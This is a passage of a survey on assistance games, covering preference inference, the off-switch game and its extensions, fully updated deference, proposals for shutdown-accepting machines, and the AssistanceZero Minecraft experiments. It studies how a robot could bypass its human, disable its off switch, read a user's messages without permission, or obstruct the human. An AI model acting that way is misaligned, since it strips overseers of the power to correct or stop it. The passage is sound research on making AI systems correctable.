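Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer who has no list of a person's biases cannot infer both the biases and the reward function from her behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of her rationality and biases. The observer sees the policy π and wants to find the pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. To isolate this problem, they assume the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, so more observation would not help.

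Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. An observer who assumes nothing about planners therefore can't rule out any reward function. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, the loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss.

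Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. In the garden, all of these pairs predict the long route:

| Planner | Reward function | Why she takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly rational | −1 per step, −10 for crossing | To protect her flowers |
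| Indifferent, always produces this policy | 0 everywhere | She would do so whatever she wanted |
| Greedy, takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever action she in fact takes, 0 for any other | She wants each of these steps for its own sake |
| Anti-greedy, takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever action she in fact takes, 0 for any other | She always does what she likes least |
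| Exact opposite of the first planner | +1 per step, +10 for crossing | She acts against her own wishes |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Each needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines of program. No pair can be much simpler, because every pair has to reproduce the policy. They argue that the accurate pair is longer, because it has to describe both what the person wants and all the particular ways she goes wrong. A preference for short programs therefore favours the degenerate pairs.

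The last row is more worrying. It differs from the first row only by two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the length of a program. A robot that accepted it would cross the flowerbed every day, for a supposed return of 12 instead of 6, and would treat this as helping an owner who can't act in her own interest.

More environments solved the problem for mud and flowers, but they would not solve this one, because an arbitrary planner can fit her behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity is partly informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the correct pair is the shortest. They reply that no reasonable language would do this, but concede that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

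They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the person's planner or reward function, which behaviour alone cannot supply. They don't claim that such assumptions are hard to find. People constantly judge one another to be irrational, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

An observer can defend these assumptions on other grounds, for example by studying people on tasks where their goal is clear. If a chess player has agreed to play to win, her losing moves show how her planning fails, and an observer could use the same model of her planning to interpret what she does in her garden. This assumes that she really wanted to win and that she makes similar mistakes elsewhere. Most people would accept both assumptions, at least roughly, and neither is about what she wants from her garden.

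A second approach treats many biases as good uses of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult to carry out, and object that it equates human goals with evolution's. A third approach is to ask the person what she wants. Her answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational speaker would say the opposite of what she meant. But we can assume that people mostly try to say what they mean about as safely as we can assume anything about people.

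The theorem therefore rules out learning preferences from behaviour without assumptions, but it doesn't show that reasonable assumptions lead to bad results. It also affects Russell's principle that behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences, because the designers of an assistance game have to supply the model that connects θ to what the owner does. They could make the robot uncertain about that model too by giving it a prior over planners, but if two planners explain all possible behaviour equally well, the robot's relative confidence in them will depend only on that prior.

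### A written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also a kind of behaviour. Designers usually have particular situations in mind when they write one, so the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it based on the environment she wrote it for.

Suppose the owner of the garden chooses between a reward function with a penalty of 10 for crossing, which makes the robot go around, and one with no penalty, which makes it cross. Suppose also that she is more likely to write a function the better its results are by her own standard, following the same exponential rule with α = 0.5. She then writes the penalty with probability 0.95 if c is 10 and 0.12 if c is 0. These are the same as the probabilities of the long walk, so seeing the written penalty raises the robot's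 confidence that c is 10 from 0.30 to 0.77, as one demonstration of the long walk would.

A robot that takes its reward function literally would be certain, and would treat the penalty of 10 as exact. But in this garden any penalty above 4 has the same effect, so her choice of 10 over 20 may mean nothing. If the robot later works where the way around is 15 steps longer, it would cross. A robot that considered why she chose the number would think it quite possible that she wanted it to go around.

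The difference is clearest on new kinds of terrain. Suppose the robot moves to a garden with a newly sown lawn, which the written function doesn't mention. A robot that takes the function literally gives the lawn a penalty of zero and drives over it. But the owner had a garden without a lawn in mind, where ignoring lawns worked equally well whether or not she cared about them. The omission is therefore no evidence of her preference, and the robot should keep its prior belief about lawns.

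Uncertainty about the penalty may not be enough to keep the robot off the lawn. If the robot assigns probability 0.3 to a penalty of 10 for crossing, and crossing saves 4 steps, then crossing still has the higher expected return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. They solved the inference approximately and tested the resulting plans in simulated MDPs. Their results suggest that the method can reduce both the side effects of a badly specified reward and reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

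The method must be given the environment the designer had in mind. If the owner had considered lawns and decided that they didn't matter, the robot would needlessly take the long way around every lawn. She would then have to correct it, but this would be less trouble than reseeding a damaged lawn.

### Several imperfect experts

Most of these methods assume one expert whose behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Large collections of human behaviour seldom meet that condition, particularly the text and judgements that developers use to train language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) deals with several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. The method keeps every reward function compatible with the demonstrations instead of choosing one at the start. The paper proves that this set can only shrink as demonstrations are added, and gives conditions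 under which the method recovers the reward. It also introduces ways to handle the remaining ambiguity.

The experiments cover a grid world, as in most earlier IRL work, and the fine-tuning of a large language model. For large problems, the algorithm works from recorded data and approximates the reward, since nobody could list a reward for every possible piece of text.

Keeping a set of reward functions is more cautious than picking the one with the widest margin, because the program doesn't discard a possibility until a demonstration counts against it. In the garden, if the owner's behaviour is optimal, Ng and Russell's condition gives the set of all c of at least 4. If she may fall short of the best return by up to 2, a single long walk shows only that c is at least 2. If she may fall short by any amount, the walk excludes no value of c, so the method still depends on an assumption about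 how far the demonstrators fall short.

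## Whether an uncertain machine accepts being switched off

A robot that learns from human behaviour can treat a person reaching for its off switch as evidence that it was about to do harm. Much of Russell's case for uncertain machines rests on this idea. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Russell claims that a machine unsure of its goal has a reason to let them. The claim is a theorem about a small game, and later researchers have found that it can fail when the game changes.

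### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the question to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that has utility u for a human. She knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which gives utility u. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
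- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which gives u, or switches it off, which gives 0.

As in any assistance game, the robot and the human share the same payoff. If she is rational, she lets the robot go ahead when u is positive and switches it off when u is negative, so waiting gives max(u, 0). For every possible u, this is at least as large as u and at least as large as 0. Taking the average over the robot's belief gives

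E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can expect without her. Waiting is therefore never worse. To see when it is strictly better, let G be the expected gain from cases where the action helps and L the expected loss from cases where it harms:

G = P(u > 0) · E[u | u > 0]

L = P(u < 0) · E[−u | u < 0]

Acting is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth G. Waiting beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, so it is strictly better than both exactly when the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

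In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of an assistant that could book an expensive hotel but doesn't know whether its user would approve. It believes that u is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. The booking helps with probability 0.6, by 30 on average, and does harm with probability 0.4, by 20 on average, so G is 18 and L is 8. Booking at once is worth 10, and waiting is worth 18.

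This condition is narrower than the one in Russell and Norvig's textbook, which requires only that the machine be uncertain about the human's objective. A robot that believes u is between 20 and 60 is sure the action is good, even though it doesn't know how good. Acting and waiting are both worth 40, so it has no reason to prefer either.

The result also depends on the human's decision being related to u. If lightning might turn the robot off instead, and the robot survives with probability p whatever the value of u, then waiting is worth p(G − L), which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to modify a fixed utility function so that a machine would accept shutdown, a property they called corrigibility. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could achieve was a machine indifferent between disabling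 its switch and switching itself off. The uncertain robot does better because it learns something about u from the human's decision.

The theorem assumes that the human knows u and never makes a mistake, that waiting costs nothing, and that the robot can learn about u only from her decision. The game also consists of a single choice.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the value of u. In the hotel example, waiting is then worth

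18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

Booking at once is still worth 10, so the robot waits only if e is below 8/26, or about 0.31. More generally, when acting is better than switching off, the robot waits only if e is below L/(G + L).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that a robot should sometimes act without giving a person the chance to switch it off. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

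A robot that knows its reward function can't gain anything by waiting for the human, unlike an uncertain one. If it knows that u is 10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − e), so it bypasses the human if there is any chance that she will make a mistake. If she never makes one, it is indifferent between acting and waiting.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any belief about u and allow the human to make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. Let x be the probability that she stops a helpful action and y the probability that she approves a harmful one. In the hotel example, waiting is worth

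18(1 − x) − 8y

If she never stops a helpful booking, waiting is worth at least 10 even if she approves every harmful one, so the robot has no reason to bypass her. But if she stops 45% of the helpful bookings, waiting is worth at most 9.9, even if she catches every harmful one. A robot that expects the action to help therefore has more reason to bypass a supervisor who often stops helpful actions than one who approves harmful ones.

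Wängberg and colleagues derive their formula by treating a person who makes mistakes as a perfectly rational player who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. This odd description doesn't affect the result, because when there are only two options, the wrong one is also the worst one.

People also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a Boltzmann-rational human, who lets the robot go ahead with probability

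π(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. In the hotel example with β = 10, she chooses wrongly about 14% of the time, mostly when u is near zero. Waiting is worth about 16.5. If she made mistakes at the same overall rate whatever the stakes, it would be worth only 14.4.

When the robot's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

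Δ = σ² · E[π′(u)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′(u) is the rate at which the human's probability of approval rises with u, and P(correction) is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because her corrections depend on u, and it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. The second term is what the robot would lose if her corrections did not depend on u.

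### Obeying orders and inferring preferences

A human who works with a robot for a long time gives many orders, and the robot can compare each one with what it has already learned about her. Smitha Milli and colleagues, including Russell, studied this case in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They found that if the human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can produce more value for her than one that follows every order literally.

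Suppose the garden's owner has c = 10 and tells the robot which route to take each morning. If she is Boltzmann-rational with α = 0.5, she orders the short route by mistake about 5% of the time. A robot that always obeys gets an average return of about −6.3. A robot that has correctly inferred c = 10 ignores the mistaken orders and gets −6, a gain of 0.3. But a robot that has wrongly inferred c = 0 takes the short route across the bed every morning, whatever she says, and gets −12.

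Milli and colleagues likewise found that a robot performs worse when it has the wrong model of what the human cares about or how rational she is. They studied ways for a robot to detect such errors and concluded that robots should sometimes disobey but should err on the side of obedience.

### Fully updated deference

As the robot learns more about u, it has less reason to wait. The table shows the hotel example as the robot rules out the worst outcomes, with u equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining range.

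| Range the robot considers possible | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 0.31 |
| −20 to 60 | 20 | 22.5 | 0.10 |
| −10 to 60 | 25 | 25.7 | 0.03 |
| 20 to 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In the last row, waiting is worth 40(1 − e), so any chance of human error makes the robot act. The human is no less reliable than before, but the robot bypasses her because, under its beliefs, her judgement no longer adds any value.

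This is the basis of an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* starts from the idea that we could persuade an uncertain AI to accept shutdown because we know something about its true goal that it doesn't. But the AI may do better to learn the goal by observing us. Once it has learned everything it can from us, it has "fully updated" and no longer has this reason to defer.

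The robot may disable the switch even before it has finished learning. Suppose it could find out u by reading the user's old messages, which would lower the payoff by 1, and that she makes mistakes 10% of the time. Waiting for her decision is worth 15.4, while disabling the switch, reading the messages and then deciding alone is worth 17. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit of their model, that a robot with other sources of information may have an incentive to do this.

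A robot that has correctly learned what the human wants serves her better by ignoring her mistakes, as the car does with the toddler. But people want an off switch largely in case the designers got something wrong. Suppose the robot believes that u is between 20 and 60, when its bookings are actually spread evenly between −40 and 60. It books every time and produces an average of 10. Waiting for a human who makes mistakes 10% of the time would have produced an average of 15.4. The robot could not detect this loss from its own calculation, which gives the same answer whether its belief is right or wrong.

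Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is sure that people want paperclips but unsure which colour they prefer. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask about colours, but not to let anyone stop it from making paperclips.

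In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey made a similar point about programming errors. He constructed scenarios in which a mistake in the set of possible reward functions removes the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. An assistance game can therefore fail to make a robot accept correction precisely when its designers have made a mistake. Carey argued for systems whose obedience to a shutdown command depends on something smaller and easier to verify than the entire prior.

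The robot has no reason to wait if its uncertainty is between reward functions that behaviour can't distinguish, such as minding mud and minding broken flowers. It may never become certain which is true, but if the owner would press the switch equally often under both, the robot learns nothing about that from a press.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the human perfectly rational. In one example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives these payoffs:

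| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the assistant always waits. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she switches the assistant off. With version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she lets the assistant continue. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which gives an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Always waiting lowers the average because a human with version 1.0 can't see that the legacy code is safe, so she stops code that would have worked. The best plan therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking her, even though both players want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

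In this example, if the assistant can tell the human which code it has, she can make the right decision in all four cases. The average rises to 2, and the assistant can always defer. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one player's observations add nothing to the other's, the better-informed player can make every decision. An assistant that already has all of the human's relevant information therefore never needs to defer to her, which is a worry with very capable systems.

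Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a human who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an assistant that always waits, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, which raises the average to 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always waiting. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which allowing the assistant one extra message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

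These results concern the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff. In the first example, requiring the assistant to always wait lowers the payoff by 0.75 on average. A designer might reasonably accept that loss to have a machine that people can always stop, but the assistant has no reason to accept it under its own objective.

### Learning preferences before the decision

In the original game, the robot's belief about u is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models how the robot could form this belief. The human first sends the robot a message that records her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utility function, then decides whether to keep the status quo, replace it with a new option or defer to her. Economists call this a signalling game because a player with private information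 sends a message to one without it.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is always optimal if the human is rational and the robot is uncertain. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot's uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for it to defer. They also find that she has no reason to misreport her preferences unless she knows that she is about to make a particular mistake. In that case, she might do better to send a misleading message that steers the robot towards the same choice.

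They ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random utility function and 30 of the human's choices, some of them mistaken. They compared three methods that estimate a probability distribution over her utility with one that produces a single best estimate. The robot with the single estimate never deferred, while the other three sometimes did. This follows from the theory, because a robot that treats its estimate as exact calculates that deferring only gives her a chance to choose the worse option. The simulation confirms the calculation but provides no evidence about how trained systems behave. The paper treats an ordinary neural network as a single-estimate method, although a group of networks can represent uncertainty, as in Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant-watering tests.

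If the communication needed to defer to the human lowers the reward even slightly, a robot that is certain always bypasses her, even if she is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot can tolerate some loss. In the hotel example, with a human who makes no mistakes, it waits as long as waiting lowers the reward by less than 8. Once it has narrowed the range of possible values to between −10 and 60, the loss has to be below about 0.7.

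*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a human who finds some options incomparable. Suppose she cares about both comfort and cost and has no fixed way to trade one off against the other. If the robot makes her choose between two hotels, she may give more weight to comfort on Monday and more to cost on Tuesday, and so reverse her choice. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function treats this as a mistake and underestimates her reliability. If it is also certain of its estimate, it has a reason to bypass her.

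Benavoli and colleagues' solution is to let the human answer that she can't choose. The robot then learns several utility functions instead of one and compares options on all of them. They prove that if she is rational, no other option is better than deferring to her on all of these functions. This is weaker than the original theorem because acting immediately may also pass this test, and the robot then needs some other reason to wait.

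### Keeping a reason to defer

Fully updated deference and wrong priors are both problems of overconfidence, so designers can try giving the robot a prior that assigns some probability to serious harm. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that u is between 20 and 60 but assigns probability 0.01 to a disaster worth −1,000. G is then 39.6 and L is 10, so the robot waits if the human's error rate is below about 0.20. Without the possibility of disaster, any chance of human error would lead it to act without waiting.

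This protection can weaken as the robot gathers evidence. If the probability of disaster falls to 0.0001, the robot waits only if the error rate is below about 0.0025. The designers also have to include the right kind of disaster in the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that serves a population of customers and sees a noisy estimate of what each one wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had many possible actions.

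A better model of human error also helps. If the human recognises every disaster and errs only by stopping helpful actions, the robot with a 1% chance of disaster waits unless she stops more than about a quarter of the helpful actions. The original game's Boltzmann-rational human is similar, because she rarely makes a mistake when the stakes are high. But people may fail to recognise a disaster when it depends on something only the robot knows, as with the modern code on the old operating system.

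Defenders can also treat deference as something to check in each design. Given a prior, a model of the human and a set of options, a designer can calculate whether waiting is best, as in the hotel example. The calculation can become too hard in larger problems. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies in their version of the game is NP-hard. The designer's calculation also relies on the same prior and model of the human that the robot uses, so an error in either can make an unsafe design look safe.

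### Accepting shutdown without being uncertain

Other researchers want a machine to accept shutdown even after it has learned everything it can. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the aim as an AI that follows one goal while its shutdown button is unpressed and a different goal once someone presses it. The difficulty is that the AI may interfere with the button to keep its current goal, and designers have to prevent this.

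Benavoli and colleagues summarise two results by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The first is that a machine that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and a machine that prefers the button to be pressed will try to get someone to press it. The second is that a machine that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

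Thornley and Sami Petersen have explored incomplete preferences as a possible solution. The machine would have preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. This differs from the indifference that Soares and colleagues studied, because a slightly better hotel booking would give an indifferent machine a reason to protect the button but needn't give one to a machine with incomplete preferences. Similarly, someone undecided between two countries may stay undecided if the risk of poverty in one falls slightly. Thornley and Petersen still have to show that such a machine can make sensible choices over time.

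Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic ordering, which gives obedience to the shutdown instruction strict priority over the machine's other tasks. The machine first compares how well two options obey the human's instruction about shutdown, and considers the bookings only if both obey it equally well. The instruction can also be to stay on, so the machine has no reason to shut itself down against her wishes. Adding a fixed bonus for obedience would not guarantee that the machine obeys. If the bonus is 100 and disobeying allows three more bookings worth 60 each, the machine gains 80 by disobeying. A larger bonus fails in the same way once there are enough bookings, and with an infinite bonus the machine can't tell good bookings from bad ones.

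This ordering breaks the continuity axiom, one of the five that Bowling and colleagues require for a goal to have an ordinary reward function. The machine is also unlikely to learn the ordering reliably from examples. If the data record the human's choices but not whether she wanted the machine to shut down at the time, the machine learns whichever preference was more common. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the priority in and learning only the preferences about tasks, but they don't specify how to build it in.

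In their model, the machine knows whether an action would block a shutdown. A real machine would often have to estimate the probability. If it gave strict priority to minimizing that probability, it would give up any amount of useful work to reduce it even slightly.

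## Whether assistance games can be solved at a useful size

A robot in an assistance game asks, waits and learns only if someone can compute its policy. Computing the policy takes a few lines of arithmetic for the garden and the hotel booking, but a household robot or a software assistant has thousands of possible actions and far more possible goals. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier researchers had only solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. The main obstacle was computing time, but larger games also need a realistic model of the person.

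### Planning for two

Planning for two decision-makers who see different things is generally much harder than planning for one. A single agent in a POMDP updates one belief, but with two agents, the best action for each depends on what the other has seen, so a plan has to cover every combination of private histories. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that algorithms for the general problem take time doubly exponential in the problem's size.

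An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information. We can therefore imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. Before each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. The coordinator is a single agent, so the game reduces to the POMDP described earlier, with θ in the hidden state.

The difficulty is the number of actions available to the coordinator. Suppose the human has 5 possible actions and θ has 10 possible values. A rule assigns the human an action for each value of θ, so there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rules. If the robot also has 5 actions, the coordinator has to choose among almost 49 million combinations of a rule and a robot action at every step. An eleventh value of θ would add only 10% to the number of states but multiply the number of rules by five.

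### Removing the exponential factor

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows that the program doesn't need to list these rules. The program works backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it already has candidate plans that specify how the robot will respond to each human action. Because the human knows θ, once the robot's plan is fixed she only has to choose among her own actions, and the program can compute which is best for her.

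In the garden, suppose the robot's plan is to go around the flowerbed if the owner shouts and to cross it if she doesn't. If c is 10, shouting leads to a return of −6 and silence to −12, so she shouts. If c is 0, shouting leads to −6 and silence to −2, so she stays silent. The program finds her rule from these two comparisons, without evaluating the other three. With 5 actions and 10 values of θ, it computes 50 values for each world state and robot plan, instead of testing 9.8 million rules.

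The new Bellman update is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a^H of Σ T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) · α_v(a^H)(s′)

Here s includes θ, and α_σ(s) is the value of following the robot's plan σ from s. The plan starts with the robot action a^R and continues with v(a^H) after the human takes action a^H. Σ sums over the possible next states s′, and T gives the probability of each. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

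The same method works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend only on the values of her actions, as they do for a Boltzmann-rational person. The program replaces the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to choose each one. The original reduction gave the robot an optimal policy only if the human was perfectly rational.

Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking game. A human wants one of several recipes, but the robot doesn't know which. At each step, the human and the robot can each prepare one ingredient or nothing. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the method with the update took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

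Adding ingredients makes the game harder to solve than adding recipes does, because the robot's plan has to include a response to everything the human might do. With two ingredients, each player has 3 possible actions. If the program discards no plans, the robot has 3 one-step plans, 3 × 3³ = 81 two-step plans and about 1.6 million three-step plans. With three ingredients, the numbers are 4, 1,024 and 4.4 trillion. The program does discard plans that can never be best, and it solved the three-ingredient game in five seconds.

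For larger games, Malik and colleagues used an approximate tree search, which simulates possible continuations of the game instead of listing all plans. With their update, the search could handle seven ingredients, and one of the games they solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

In the solutions, the human teaches the robot what she wants through her actions. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich, which needs bread and meat, or a soup, which also needs tomatoes. She prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that she wants a sandwich. In games with three ingredients, the pair always made the right dish, while a robot that used ordinary IRL failed up to half the time.

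This success depends heavily on how the human behaves. In simulations with four recipes, pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught in this way. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she made mistakes. A pilot study with real participants found some evidence that people teach a robot they are working with, but Malik and colleagues describe it as very preliminary.

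### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues handled much larger games by fixing a model of the human and computing only the assistant's best response to it. Shah and colleagues had shown that fixing the human model turns the game into a single-agent POMDP. The modelled human no longer works out how best to teach this particular assistant, so the resulting pair of policies is not the best possible.

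Their game takes place in a small version of the video game Minecraft, with 11 × 10 × 10 locations and ten block types, including air. A human player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment. The reward parameter θ is the complete plan of the house, and it has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. A correct placement or removal earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, whichever player makes it. The plans come from a collection of houses people had built in Minecraft, and the researchers kept some for testing.

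The assistant can be useful before it knows the goal in detail. Once the human has marked the outline of the house, the assistant can dig out the foundation knowing very little else about the house, but it needs to know much more to add the decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that tries out actions and raises the probability of those that lead to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plans, but it was almost useless as an assistant that couldn't see them.

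| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, with reward only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training to place correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

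These figures are averages over 1,000 runs with test houses and a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because the reward was too noisy to learn from. The reward includes points for the human's actions, which the assistant affects only indirectly. Even a sensible guess about the next block is sometimes wrong and loses a point, and the noise builds up over up to 1,500 steps. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant places is wrong, so the easiest thing to learn from the reward is to build nothing.

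Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduces the noise, but the task is no longer an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could have an incentive to stop the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the Go and chess program. AlphaZero searches ahead through possible moves, for which it needs to know what each move leads to and what reward it earns. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a plan the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs, or heads:

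- a policy head, which suggests actions for the assistant
- a value head, which estimates the total future reward
- a goal head, which gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house
- a human-action head, which predicts what the human will do next.

At each step of the search, the program picks an action for the assistant and draws a human action from the network's prediction. It works out the resulting state, adds both actions to the history and runs the network again to update the prediction of the goal. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals. For example, if the network gives probability 0.7 to the goal having a stone block at some location, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At probability 0.4, the expected reward would be −0.2, so the assistant would do better to wait or work elsewhere.

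During training, the policy head learns to match the search's choices, the value head learns from the rewards that followed, and the human-action head from the simulated human's actions. The goal head learns from the true house plan, so it doesn't have to infer the house from a noisy total reward.

The search mattered mainly for training. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched it off after training and let the policy head choose actions directly, the assistant still built 27% of the house. Without memory, the assistant contributed nothing, because it could no longer combine what it had learned from the human's earlier actions.

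### Which model of the human works

An assistant that responds perfectly to a simulated human may not help a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds. Two learned to maximise reward while building houses alone, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of real people. The other three used piKL, which combines imitation with search to find actions that earn reward but stay close to what a person would do.

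| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The error is the cross-entropy on recordings of people building alone, and lower is better. The two imitation rows show the models trained on all the recordings. The reward-maximising models predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people do. Plain imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind the human pace. Imitation with search predicted actions almost as well and built at close to human speed.

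Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models also performed worst when paired with the other models. This casts some doubt on much of the theory, because the PPO model approximates a Boltzmann-rational person, the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning and in several versions of the off-switch game. At least in this task, a model based on recordings of real people was better than one based on that assumption.

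### Comparison with imitation, and a test with people

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant in roughly the way developers train language models before RLHF. They generated 10,000 building sessions with an imitation model and trained a network to predict the next action without seeing the plans. They then fine-tuned it on recordings of an experienced player acting as the assistant. Paired with the best human model, this assistant reduced the human's building actions only from 245 to 241. The AssistanceZero assistant reduced them to 179 and built 26% of the house.

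In the human study, 16 participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with an expert human assistant, in varying order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the other wrong ones.

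The study shows that a trained assistant can take account of its uncertainty about a very large set of goals and act usefully. It does not show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because it had no RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this omission by noting that RLHF asks people to compare single responses, and that it is hard to judge whether a single step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The imitation-trained assistant was also a fairly weak baseline, because it was fine-tuned on only nine recorded sessions, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation.

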